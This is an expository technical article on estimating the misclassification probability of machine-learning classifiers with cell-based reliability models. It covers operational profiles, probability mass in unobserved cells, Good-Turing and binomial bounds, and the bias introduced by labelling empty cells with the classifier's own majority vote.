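# Unobserved cells and unverified operational probability in cell-based reliability models for machine learning

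## How a cell-based reliability model works and which inputs it leaves out

A cell-based reliability model estimates how often a machine-learning classifier will give wrong answers in use. A classifier assigns a label to each input, such as "red" or "green" to a camera image of a traffic light. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into many small regions, called cells, and estimates the classifier's error rate in each one. The overall estimate is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability that an input from the real application falls in each cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method for deep-learning classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it to images, two kinds of robot and a medical decision tool in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments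 for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

Calculating the average requires an error rate for every cell, but in practice the evidence never covers them all. Some cells contain no data, some would cost too much to test, and some inputs lie outside what the assessor modelled. If the reliability target is strict, the error rate the assessor assigns to these cells and inputs can determine whether the classifier passes.

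### From the operational profile to a weighted sum

The reliability of software depends on how people use it, because a fault causes more failures when people call the function that contains it more often. Software engineers therefore describe use by an operational profile (OP), the probability distribution over the inputs that a system receives in use. For continuous inputs, the OP is a density, Op(x).

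The quantity of interest is the probability of misclassification per random input, abbreviated pmi and written λ. It is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label to the next operational input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise, and the integral runs over the whole input space. If inputs arrive independently from an unchanging OP, λ is also the long-run share of inputs that the classifier mislabels. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, had already defined the same OP-weighted error for a discrete set of inputs and equated it with the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. That is the usual measure for systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers can therefore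 use an estimate of λ directly in the kind of safety argument they already make for conventional systems.

Nobody can compute the integral directly, because the correct label is unknown for nearly every x. Cells make the problem manageable. Suppose that m cells cover the input space without overlapping, and let Op_i be the share of the OP that falls in cell i, the integral of Op(x) over that cell. The integral for λ then splits into m pieces, one per cell. Multiplying and dividing each piece by Op_i turns it into Op_i times the integral of I(x) Op(x)/Op_i over the cell. The ratio Op(x)/Op_i is the density of an input given that it falls in cell i, so the remaining integral is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from that cell. With λ_i for this probability, the result is

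λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

This is the law of total probability and involves no approximation. Cells with Op_i = 0 have no conditional density, but they add nothing to the sum. All the assumptions come in when the assessor has to find values for Op_i and λ_i.

λ_i is called unastuteness, which is one minus astuteness. Astuteness is robustness with respect to the correct label. A classifier is robust in a small region if its answer stays the same throughout the region, whether or not the answer is right. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. An assessor can measure robustness just by running the classifier, but measuring astuteness also requires knowing the cell's correct label. This requirement causes much of the difficulty with unobserved cells.

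Zhao, Huang and colleagues keep each cell smaller than the distance between the classes, so that two inputs with different correct labels cannot fall in the same cell. One labelled data point then gives the correct label for its whole cell, and the assessor can test any number of other inputs in that cell without paying a person to label them.

### The four steps on the Siemens example

Both papers use a running example from a student competition that Siemens held in 2021. One player chooses a subset S of the unit square and a probability distribution P on the square, then draws a sample of points from P. Points inside S are labelled red and all others green. The other player sees only the labelled points and has to train a classifier and state an upper bound on the probability that it will mislabel the next point. The two coordinates stand for sensor data that has already been reduced to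 two numbers. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of error, although calling a red point green is dangerous and the reverse only wastes time.

Zhao (2021) gives the procedure as four numbered steps in the workshop slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*.

The assessor first partitions the input space. From the distances between data points with different labels, Dong and colleagues estimate a separation of 0.004013. They choose square cells with a side of 0.004, just below the estimate, which gives a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells, each with an area of 0.000016. (Both papers call 0.004 the cell's "radius", though in this example it is the side length.)

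The next step is to estimate the OP by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps into a density. Op_i is approximately the density at the centre of the cell times the cell's area. This works only if the data come from real use or resemble it. Training sets often do not, because developers like equal numbers of examples from each class. However, this step needs no labels, so a more representative data set is practical to collect in many applications.

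Dong and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a bump width of 0.2, which is fifty times the side of a cell. A cell with no data points therefore still receives a positive weight, which comes from data points that may lie dozens of cells away. The Gaussian bumps also extend past the edges of the square, so the weights of the 62,500 cells add up to slightly less than one unless the assessor rescales them.

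In the third step, the assessor estimates λ_i for each cell by drawing random points uniformly from the cell, running the classifier on them, and taking the share of answers that differ from the correct label. When errors are so rare that plain sampling would miss them, as in robust image classifiers, the assessor uses a more efficient sampling scheme. Zhao, Huang and colleagues take the correct label from the data in the cell or, if there are none, from a majority vote among the classifier's own answers there. They set λ_i to 1 if the data points in a cell have different labels.

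The last step multiplies each λ_i by its Op_i and adds up the products. The model then calculates the variance of this total from the uncertainties in both factors, assuming all the estimates are independent, and uses that variance to set an upper confidence bound.

For the Siemens data, the estimate of λ is 0.004891, while the unweighted average over cells is 0.002982. The estimate is higher because the OP gives more weight to cells where the data are densest, near the middle of the square. The border between red and green also runs through this area, and most errors happen close to it.

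The 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, which is 0.000008 above the estimate. (The table in Dong and colleagues lists 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound follows from their formula only if that number is a standard deviation.) This margin may be too narrow. It accounts for random error in the cell weights and in the simulated tests, but not for the possibility that an empty cell is mislabeled, because the calculation treats every label as known once the assessor has assigned it.

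### Where operational probability escapes verification

A cell counts as verified if its failure rate is based on a known correct label and an evaluation. Even a verified rate depends on assumptions, such as inputs being evenly spread within the cell, but there is evidence about the cell itself. The unverified mass, u, is the operational probability of all inputs outside verified cells, and it has four sources.

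Inputs in empty cells are the most obvious omission. A sample of n points can occupy at most n cells, so 10,000 points on the Siemens grid would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty. Dong and colleagues distinguish empty cells that will fill as the system is used and more data arrive from those that will stay empty forever, such as a cell of random coloured pixels. They expect most to stay empty, because once cells are small enough, only a small share correspond to physically plausible images, and even fewer to images that could occur in the given application. They then treat all empty cells alike "for simplicity".

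The distinction matters for the weighted sum, though. A cell that no plausible input will ever occupy has an Op_i of zero or close to it, so its failure rate has almost no effect on the sum. All the operational probability in empty cells belongs to those that later data could fill. But both kinds of cell look the same in the data, and a smoothed density gives some weight to both. An assessor who overestimates the weight of impossible inputs will waste effort on errors that cannot happen, or make the reliability estimate too pessimistic because of them.

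The model also leaves out cross-boundary cells, which contain data points with different correct labels, because they have no single label against which to judge the classifier. The Siemens grid has none at the start, because its cells are narrower than the smallest gap between differently labelled points. Such cells can appear later, since that gap can only shrink as the sample grows. In a synthetic dataset with denser points, Dong and colleagues found a gap of 0.002001, about half the size of the gap in the Siemens data, which required 250,000 cells. They recommend that assessors keep re-estimating the gap during operation and redraw the grid when it changes significantly.

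Siemens stipulates that the classes do not overlap, and every point of the square is either red or green, so the two colours meet along a border. If the border runs from the top edge to the bottom edge, it passes through all 250 rows of the grid and, unless it follows the grid lines, cuts through at least one cell in each. Those cells have two correct labels, even if the data include only one of them. Some operational inputs will land in the strip along the border unless P gives that strip no probability. Until two conflicting points turn up in the same cell, the assessor will record it as empty or as an ordinary cell with one label. The number of observed cross-boundary cells is therefore a lower limit on the number that the border crosses, and in this example the border lies where the OP is dense.

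The third source is the limited budget for evaluation, which matters far more than the others for images. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore replace the full grid with a list of small regions around their n data points and draw k of these at random for evaluation.

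This procedure omits probability in two ways. Regions without data never get onto the list, and listed regions that aren't drawn don't get evaluated. The second omission matters because evaluation is slow. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, Dong and colleagues report 6.74 seconds per region, so the whole list would take about 112 hours of computing. In one comparison they evaluated 25,000 regions, which would take about 47 hours at that rate. They acknowledge both omissions, but the variance they compute reflects only the random draw of k regions. For errors in the list itself, they refer to the conventional checks on a sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample.

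Finally, the model leaves out inputs from outside the domain it describes. Engineers state the conditions under which a system should work as its operational design domain (ODD). The concept comes from automated driving, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes it for AI systems in general. The ODD of a traffic-light reader might specify daylight, a clean lens and a maximum speed. These are conditions in the world, whereas cells are regions of the input space, so someone has to translate the conditions into regions of that space. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its approach to vision-based aircraft landing, defines the ODD in the input space as the set of all images that comply with the stated conditions. It treats the in-distribution domain, roughly the images that resemble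 the data, as a separate set. An image can satisfy every condition in the ODD and still resemble nothing in the dataset, in which case it belongs with the empty cells.

In the Siemens example, no input can fall outside the unit square because P is defined only on it. Camera images, however, can fall outside a classifier's defined input space. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the system architecture to give the classifier only inputs consistent with that space. Where that protection is imperfect, the cell weights are wrong without any visible sign. Suppose that the assessor estimates the OP from data collected entirely inside the ODD, but 1% of the images in real use come from outside it. The estimated weights still add up to one, so each is too high by about 1%, and the images from outside the ODD have no weight. The failure rate to assign to those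 images depends partly on whether the system can detect them and fall back on something safer.

These sources overlap. A region can be both empty and too expensive to test. If the grid covers every possible combination of pixels, an image from outside the ODD also falls into some cell, which is probably empty. Adding separate figures for each source would therefore count some probability more than once. It is safer to subtract the total weight of the verified cells from one, provided that the weights refer to all the inputs the system receives and not just those the dataset covers.

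### Many empty cells need not hold much probability

An assessment can cover much of the probability even when nearly all cells on a fine grid are empty, because cells of equal size can have very unequal probabilities. Two invented profiles on the Siemens grid of 62,500 cells illustrate this. Suppose that the assessor draws 10,000 points. Under the even profile, every cell is equally likely. Under the concentrated profile, 99% of the probability is spread evenly over 500 cells and the remaining 1% evenly over the others. The table gives the expected values for both profiles and shows how they change if the assessor halves the side of the cells while the profile stays the same.

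| Profile | Grid | Share of cells empty | Operational probability in empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 250 × 250 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Even | 500 × 500 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Concentrated | 250 × 250 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Concentrated | 500 × 500 | 99.2% | 1.7% |

On the coarser grid, the concentrated profile leaves more cells empty than the even one but puts about one eighty-fifth of the probability in them. Samples are more likely to fall in probable cells, so the cells they miss tend to be improbable. When the profile is very uneven, even tens of thousands of missed cells can have little probability in total. Under the even profile the count and the probability agree, but an assessor who does not know the profile cannot tell from the count which row of the table applies.

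Smaller cells make it safer to assume one correct label per cell, but they also spread the same data over more cells, so more of the operational probability falls in cells with no data. Under the concentrated profile, halving the cell side raises the share of empty cells only from 99.0% to 99.2%, but the operational probability in those cells rises by about 70%.

### The identity behind every treatment of unverified inputs

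The weighted sum splits into a verified and an unverified part. Write λ_V for the failure rate of the verified cells taken together: the sum of Op_i λ_i over those cells, divided by their total probability, 1 − u. Write λ_U for the failure rate of everything else. Then

λ = (1 − u) λ_V + u λ_U

This is exact, like the sum it comes from. The evaluations estimate λ_V. By definition, nobody has measured λ_U, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the evaluations alone leave λ uncertain over a range of width u.

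Even a small u can leave pmi too uncertain to judge after careful testing. An invented classifier with λ_V = 0.0005 and u = 0.01 has a pmi between 0.000495 and 0.010495. Siemens suggests in its challenge that a misclassification probability of 0.001 or lower could suffice for safety-related applications, with much lower values for safety-critical ones. This classifier meets the 0.001 target only if it fails on no more than about 5% of its unverified inputs. More tests in the verified cells cannot show whether it does. Even if they showed that λ_V was exactly zero, the classifier would still have to fail on no more than 10% of the unverified inputs to meet the target.

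To state a value for λ, an assessor must therefore estimate u and choose a default rate, w, to stand in for the unknown λ_U.

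## Estimating how much operational probability lies in unobserved cells

To estimate u, an assessor has to estimate the probability of cells that contain no data points. One way is to smooth the data into a density that also covers the empty cells. Another is to infer their probability from the number of cells that contain exactly one data point. The assessor can also fix the list of verified cells, collect fresh inputs from operation and count how many fall outside the list. These methods can give very different answers for the same data, mainly because smoothing makes assumptions about the shape of the profile that the two counting methods do not.

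### What a smoothed density gives to empty cells

Zhao and colleagues estimate the OP by Gaussian kernel density estimation. In two dimensions, the density estimated from n data points X_1, …, X_n is

Op(x) = (1/(nh²)) Σ K((x − X_j)/h)

Here K is the standard Gaussian density and h is the bandwidth. (The paper prints h where this formula has h². That is correct in one dimension, but on the square it would give weights too small to produce the reported estimates.) The estimate spreads a weight of 1/n around each data point, and a larger bandwidth spreads it more widely. The table shows how much of that weight stays in the point's own cell on the Siemens grid when the point is at the centre of the cell.

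| Bandwidth h | Bandwidth in cell widths | Share of the point's weight that stays in its own cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.004 | 1 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.006% |

At the bandwidth of 0.2 used for the Siemens data, nearly all of a point's weight goes to cells other than its own, whether or not they contain data. With a very small bandwidth, the empty cells would get almost no weight. The probability that the model assigns to empty cells therefore depends largely on how much smoothing is chosen.

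That choice can be badly wrong. Suppose the 500 cells that hold 99% of the probability in the previous section's concentrated profile are scattered evenly over the square. A sample of 10,000 points would occupy about 600 cells, or 1% of the area. A density smoothed over 50 cell widths cannot distinguish individual cells, so it would assign roughly 1% of the probability to those 600 cells and roughly 99% to the empty cells, whose true probability is about 1%.

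Cross-validation offers some protection because it fits the density to part of the data and chooses the bandwidth that best predicts the rest. In the scattered example, the held-out points would keep landing in the same few cells, so cross-validation would favour a much narrower bump if the candidates included one. It chose 0.2 for the Siemens data, which is some evidence that the Siemens profile is smooth. But cross-validation scores the density only at the held-out points, so it is a weak check on regions that contain none.

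The model's confidence bound doesn't cover this risk either. Zhao and colleagues estimate the variance of the cell weights by bootstrapping. They resample the data with replacement, refit the density each time and measure how much the weights vary. If the bump is too wide, it distorts every refit in the same way, so the variance stays small.

### Density that leaks past the edge

When points are spread evenly over the unit square, their Gaussian bumps lose an average of h/√(2π) of their weight past each edge, where h is the bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.2, this is 0.080 per edge and 0.160 for two opposite edges, which leaves 0.840. The same fraction remains in the other direction, so about 71% of the weight (0.840²) stays inside the square and about 29% falls outside.

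Unless the assessor rescales the weights to sum to one, the leaked probability contributes nothing to λ, as if the classifier never failed on those inputs. A classifier that mislabels 1% of the inputs in every cell would get an estimate of 0.71%. The Siemens points are densest near the middle of the square and probably lose less than evenly spread points would. But even a point at the exact centre loses 2.5%, so the Siemens data lose at least that much.

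Zhao and colleagues do not mention rescaling, and it is unclear from their published figures whether their prototype tool does it. There is weak evidence that it does. For a synthetic dataset whose profile they describe as flat, they report a λ of 0.008290, which is 3% above the unweighted average over cells. If the points were spread perfectly evenly, leaked probability without rescaling could only pull the estimate below that average. But the excess could also come from a sample that was slightly denser near the classifier's errors.

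Rescaling corrects the total probability but not how it is distributed over the square. For evenly spread points, the estimated density is about 25% of the true value in the corners and 98% at the centre. Dividing by 0.71 raises these to 35% and 138%, so the estimate is still too low in the corners and is now too high at the centre. An assessor can avoid most of this distortion by taking the part of each bump that falls outside the square and reflecting it back across the edge.

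The leak also interferes with a shortcut that Zhao and colleagues propose for problems with too many cells. The assessor evaluates cells in descending order of weight until their combined weight passes a threshold such as 99%. On the Siemens grid, the weights left after the leak would add up to at most 97.5%, so the assessor would run out of cells before reaching 99%.

For images, Zhao and colleagues apply a version of this shortcut in a compressed space. A neural network called a variational autoencoder reduces each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, and the assessor divides the space of these numbers into cells. They evaluate the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and the 23,000 most probable for CIFAR-10. They do not report how much of the OP those cells hold, so u is unknown in both assessments.

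### Good–Turing estimation from cells seen once

The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs no density. It estimates the missing mass, which is the operational probability of the cells that do not appear in the sample. If N₁ is the number of cells that contain exactly one of the n data points, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ N₁/n

An assessor who finds 150 such singletons among 10,000 operational inputs would estimate that 1.5% of the operational probability lies in empty cells.

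*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives the estimator by leaving out one data point at a time and checking whether it falls in a cell that contains none of the others. This happens exactly when the point is the only one in its cell. The share of such points, N₁/n, approximates the chance that the next input will land in an empty cell.

A cell with probability p stays empty through n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all cells. In a sample of n + 1 draws, the same cell has exactly one point with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. The expected number of singletons in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1, therefore equals the expected missing mass after n draws. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, credit this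 observation to Good and Turing. The assessor has only n draws, so the estimate is the number of singletons in those draws divided by n. It is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points in the example.

The estimator distinguishes between the two invented profiles from the previous section, where the number of empty cells did not indicate how much probability they held. On the 250 × 250 grid, 10,000 points from the even profile would produce about 8,520 singletons, and 10,000 from the concentrated profile would produce about 100. The estimates would be 85.2% and 1.0%, which match the true values, and the assessor would not need to know which profile generated the data.

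The singleton-based estimate requires independent draws from the OP. If a training set is balanced by class, it estimates the missing probability under the balanced distribution instead. Duplicates can also make the estimate too low. If a dataset contains two nearly identical frames of every scene, hardly any cell will be a singleton, and the estimate will be close to zero no matter how many scenes are missing from the data.

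### How far to trust a Good–Turing estimate

The estimate is nearly right on average, but an assessor has only one sample. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove inequalities that limit how far the missing mass and the number of singletons can stray from their expected values. The inequalities hold for any distribution and any sample size. As an illustration, combining two of them and replacing the unknown variance terms with their largest possible values gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 1 − 5e^(−s):

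missing mass ≤ N₁/n + 3√2 · √(s/n) + 5s/(3n)

For 95% confidence, s is ln 100, or about 4.6. With 150 singletons in 10,000 inputs, the bound is 10.7%, about seven times the estimate of 1.5%. The assessor would need about 83 million inputs to shrink the margin between the estimate and the bound to 0.1 percentage points.

Much of this margin comes from the worst-case variance terms. Suppose the assessor knew that samples of this size contain, on average, 150 singletons and 500 cells with at least two points, of which no more than 75 have exactly two. The same inequalities would then give a bound of about 3.3%. But those averages depend on the unknown profile, and using the observed counts instead requires a further argument. Ben-Hamou and colleagues derive confidence intervals from observed quantities for the case where the sample size is itself random.

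Relative accuracy is harder to guarantee. The bound shows that the absolute error shrinks as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. An estimator is consistent in the relative sense if the ratio of its estimate to the true missing mass also approaches one, and no estimator achieves this for every distribution. For example, suppose every observed cell occurs many times in a sample of n inputs. There may be no other cells, in which case the missing mass is zero, or there may be one more cell with probability 1/(10n). A sample of this size would miss that cell about 90% of the time, and would then look the same as if the cell did not exist. Any estimator would give the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

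A larger sample would probably include that cell, but there may be an even rarer one that it misses. If each cell is, say, a tenth as likely as the one before, then at every sample size there is some cell that the sample may or may not include. Collecting more data does not solve this problem unless the assessor knows how the tail continues. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the Good–Turing estimate is consistent in the relative sense when the distribution has a heavy tail. In that case, rare cells are so numerous that singletons keep accumulating as the sample grows. Fine cells over camera images may well produce such a tail, but the assessor would have to defend this assumption about the profile.

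The estimate can also be wrong when the number of cells is small. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), which applies the method to undiscovered software defects, gives the example of a sample that includes every class. The true missing mass is then zero, but each class that occurred only once still adds 1/n to the estimate. Underestimating the missing mass is more dangerous for a safety claim, and the estimate is zero whenever a sample has no singletons, even if the sample is small.

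*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses a related statistic, (N₁ + 1)/(n + 1), as a p-value for testing whether the next label will be new. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the statistic above zero and the test conservative in finite samples. The p-value controls the test's error rate, but it is not an upper limit on the missing mass.

### Counting fresh inputs outside the verified cells

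The assessor can get a much tighter bound by splitting the work into two stages. The assessor first evaluates cells and fixes the list of verified ones, then draws n fresh inputs from operation and counts how many fall outside the list. Each input falls outside it with probability u, so the count follows a binomial distribution whatever the operational profile is.

If none of the fresh inputs lands outside, the 95% upper bound is the value of u at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

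(1 − u)^n = 0.05

For n = 3,000, this gives u = 0.0998%. With three inputs outside the list, the bound would be 0.26%. If 10,000 fresh inputs included 150 outside the list, the estimate would be 1.5%, as in the Good–Turing example, but the upper bound would be about 1.7% instead of 10.7%. The bound is lower because the list is fixed before the fresh inputs arrive, whereas the Good–Turing calculation uses the same data to determine which cells are empty and to estimate their probability.

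This method also doesn't require labels for the fresh inputs, since the assessor only needs to find out which cell each one falls in. Unlike Good–Turing, which covers only the empty cells, the count covers all of u as long as nothing has filtered the fresh inputs beforehand. That includes cells the assessor skipped for lack of budget and inputs from outside the ODD.

The bound is valid only if the fresh inputs are independent and representative of use. Consecutive video frames are not independent. If 3,000 frames come from 30 drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, they are equivalent to closer to 30 independent draws than 3,000. With 30 draws, the bound for a clean result rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. It is harder to check whether the inputs are representative. A sample from summer driving can tightly bound u for summer conditions but can't bound it for driving in snow.

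The inputs must also be fresh, because the data that the assessor used to find the occupied cells all fall inside those cells and would always give a count of zero. The fresh sample would also give zero if the assessor labelled the inputs that fell outside, added their cells to the list and counted again. The original upper bound remains valid after such an addition, because a longer list can only lower u, but a tighter bound requires another sample. With a fixed amount of data, the assessor has to decide how much to use for finding and labelling cells and how much to hold back for the count.

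Applied to raw images, the method would probably give a value of u close to one. Two photographs of the same object taken a moment apart usually differ, in at least some pixels, by more than the width of the small regions that Dong and colleagues evaluate, so most fresh images would probably fall outside every region on the list. Cells in a compressed space, like those Zhao and colleagues use, would probably contain more of the fresh images. But each cell would also cover a larger and more varied set of images, which makes it harder to defend the assumption of one correct label per cell.

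### Why finer cells raise the missing mass

In the previous section, halving the side length of the cells raised the missing mass under both invented profiles. Splitting cells can never lower the missing mass, because every part of an empty cell is also empty.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect on real data. It defines blind-spot mass as the total operational probability of states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. A state plays the same role as a cell. With τ = 1, blind-spot mass is the missing mass. A higher τ suits an assessor who wants several observations of a state before relying on a classifier there.

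The public test data are 1,533 five-second windows from two people in PAMAP2, a set of recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Defining states by activity alone gives 14 states. Adding six levels of chest-sensor tilt raises the number of observed states to 44, and also adding three levels of movement intensity raises it to 78. The blind-spot mass increases as the states are defined more finely, although the recordings are the same.

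Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the operational probability lies in states seen fewer than five times. This figure comes from a finer division of a separate set of motion data, collected with an industry partner. It could not come from the 78 PAMAP2 states, because those seen fewer than five times can contain at most 78 × 4 = 312 of the 1,533 windows, or 20%. Pal and colleagues obtained the same value, 94.9%, for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

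They take the agreement between two such different fields as evidence that the problem is general. But it is weak evidence for the specific number, because both values depend on how finely someone chose to divide the states. Grouping admissions by three digits could only lower the admissions figure or leave it unchanged.

The abstract describes a Good–Turing method, but according to the methods section, all results come from plug-in frequencies. These set a state's probability to its share of the data, so a state that never occurs in the data gets a probability of zero. In the example with 150 singletons among 10,000 inputs, the plug-in estimate of the missing mass is zero, while the Good–Turing estimate is 1.5%. In PAMAP2, 14 activities, six tilts and three intensities give 252 combinations, of which 174 never occur in the sample. Some of these may be physically impossible, but plug-in frequencies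 also assign zero to those that are only rare.

The size of the error depends on the threshold. In its general form, Good–Turing estimates the total probability of states seen exactly k times as (k + 1)N_{k+1}/n, where N_{k+1} is the number of states seen k + 1 times. Summing this for k from 0 to 4 gives the share of the data in states seen one to five times. The plug-in method gives the share in states seen one to four times, so it omits the data in states seen exactly five times. At a threshold of five, the reported 95% is therefore slightly too low, if anything. At a threshold of one, which applies when a single labelled point verifies a cell, the plug-in method always gives zero.

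Even a proper Good–Turing calculation would probably underestimate the probability in unobserved cells for the PAMAP2 windows. Each window overlaps the next by half, and a person who is ironing in one window is usually still ironing in the next. Most states therefore appear in runs, which reduces the number of singletons. The two people in the sample also give little indication of how a third would move.

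### Test images that hit no known class

The same issue comes up in railway engineering, where a driverless freight train would need a classifier to detect obstacles on the track. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) divide the possible images into equivalence classes rather than a grid, and they derive these classes from the trained network's mathematics. Two images belong to the same class if a continuous path of images connects them and the network's result stays the same along that path. The main term in the estimated rate of dangerous errors is the total probability of the classes whose images contain an obstacle that the network misses.

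Training and validation data reveal only some of the classes. Peleska and colleagues therefore add a term for the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has identified yet, and count all such images as missed obstacles. To estimate this term, they test the network on batches of randomly selected images. If a batch does not include every known class, they regroup the images already tested into larger batches.

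The example used to illustrate the method has invented numbers because no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed at the time. It has 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 classes of false alarms, each with a probability of about 0.00012. Correct results account for the remaining 96%. Drawing images until every class has appeared is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets until a set of cards is complete. The expected number of draws is 52,617. Since that is only an average, the example uses larger batches of 90,000 images, which covered every class in all the simulations. It uses five batches, or 450,000 images in total.

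They then suppose that an unknown class exists, assign it a probability, scale down the probabilities of the known classes to compensate, and simulate the five batches again. Every simulated batch hits the unknown class when its probability is 0.0001, but one of the five misses it at 0.00001. They conclude that a class the tests missed could have a probability of at most 0.00001.

They attach no confidence level to this figure, but one can be calculated from the binomial formula for fresh inputs. In the example, none of the 450,000 images falls in an unknown class. If the unknown classes had a total probability of 0.00001, the chance of this result would be about 1.1%, so the limit holds with 98.9% confidence. At the 99.9% confidence that Peleska and colleagues require for their error rate, the limit would be about 0.000015. This calculation also covers all unknown classes together, whereas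 the simulation considers only one at a time.

An earlier version of the method, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), draws a stronger conclusion. It assumes a probability for an overlooked class and extends testing until the tests would very likely have hit that class. If no such class turns up, it concludes with the given confidence that the original set of classes is complete. But the tests can only rule out unknown classes with at least the assumed probability. Rarer ones may remain, and the later report's upper limit allows for them.

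Both versions depend on the same conditions as any count of fresh inputs. If an unknown class turns up, Peleska and colleagues enlarge the batches, regroup the existing images and run further tests. The images that revealed the new class cannot count as evidence that no others exist, so the binomial limit would have to use only images drawn after the last discovery. Peleska and colleagues also expect to rely heavily on data augmentation, which alters existing images to create more test images, even after real obstacle data become available. Altered copies of one photograph are not independent draws, and their mix of obstacles reflects the choices of whoever generated them. A limit based on such images would apply to the test set, and the assessor would still have to show that it holds on the track.

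## Labelling empty cells by the classifier's own majority vote

After estimating how much operational probability lies in empty cells, the assessor still has to assign those cells a failure rate. Running the classifier on points inside an empty cell takes very little compute, but the assessor has no correct labels to compare the outputs with. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct.

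Labels from neighbouring cells rarely help. On the Siemens grid, a data point determines the correct label only within 0.004013 of itself, the estimated class separation. The far side of the next cell is 0.004 from the shared edge, so the point determines the label of that whole cell only if it lies within 0.000013 of the edge.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao and colleagues therefore label empty cells by the classifier's own majority vote. Dong and colleagues keep this method for low-dimensional inputs but do not need it for images, where every region they evaluate surrounds a labelled data point. The earlier MNIST assessment by Zhao and colleagues had 170,000 cells and 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 cells were empty and were presumably labelled by the vote.

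### Why the vote cannot overstate the error in a cell with one correct label

The vote treats the most frequent answer among the points sampled from a cell as correct, so the estimated failure rate is the share of points that get any other answer. If the classifier labels 97 points red and 3 green, the cell is labelled red and its estimated failure rate is 0.03.

Let q_k be the probability that the classifier gives label k to an input drawn from the cell, and let y be the correct label. The true failure rate is

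λ_i = 1 − q_y

With enough sampled points, the vote selects the label with the largest share, and the estimate approaches

1 − max_k q_k

The labels in the maximum include the correct one, so max_k q_k is at least q_y, and the estimate is never higher than the true rate. It is too low by max_k q_k − q_y, which is zero only if no wrong label is more frequent than the correct one.

Sampling noise changes this slightly. If the assessor uses the same points for the vote and the error count, the estimate cannot exceed the true share of errors among those points. If the assessor counts errors on a separate set of points, a nearly tied vote can pick the wrong label and push the estimate slightly above the truth.

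Each empty cell contributes a shortfall of Op_i (max_k q_k − q_y) to the weighted sum. These terms are never negative, so they accumulate across cells. The confidence bound does not account for this error, because it treats every assigned label as known. A unanimous cell has an estimated failure rate and variance of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate of λ or to its margin, even if every answer is wrong.

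The proof assumes that the cell has a single correct label. If the true border between the classes crosses the cell, it has two, and the vote can overestimate the error instead. A classifier that follows the border perfectly makes no errors, but the vote would count the smaller part of the cell as mislabelled. For a straight vertical border on the Siemens grid, this would raise the unweighted average over cells by up to 0.002, depending on where the border falls between two grid lines.

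### What beating random guessing guarantees

Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by explicitly assuming that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in any given cell. With two classes, the vote requires exactly this assumption, because random guessing is right half the time and a classifier that beats it gives the correct label to more than half of the cell.

If the assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on only 10% of a two-class cell. The wrong label wins the vote, and the assessor counts the correct answers as errors. The estimated error rate is 0.1, although the true rate is 0.9. A cell with 90% accuracy would get the same estimate, so the method cannot distinguish the two. No two-class cell can get an estimate above 0.5.

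With more than two classes, the vote can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct label to 20% of a cell and the same wrong label to the other 80%. Its accuracy is twice the 10% expected from guessing, but the wrong label wins the vote. The estimated error rate is then 0.2, when the true rate is 0.8. To guarantee a correct vote, the assessor would have to assume that the classifier gives the correct label more often than any other label. Accuracy above 50% would ensure this.

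The assumption is also stronger than it sounds because the cells are so small. A classifier usually gives one answer throughout a tiny region, so its accuracy in most cells is either 0% or 100%. In those cells, it can beat random guessing only by being right everywhere. The assessor would therefore be assuming that the classifier makes mistakes only in cells that its decision boundary crosses.

Evidence of robustness cannot show that the majority label is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which covers neural networks designed to be provably robust, points out that a certificate for a wrongly classified input guarantees only that the classifier gives nearby inputs the same wrong label.

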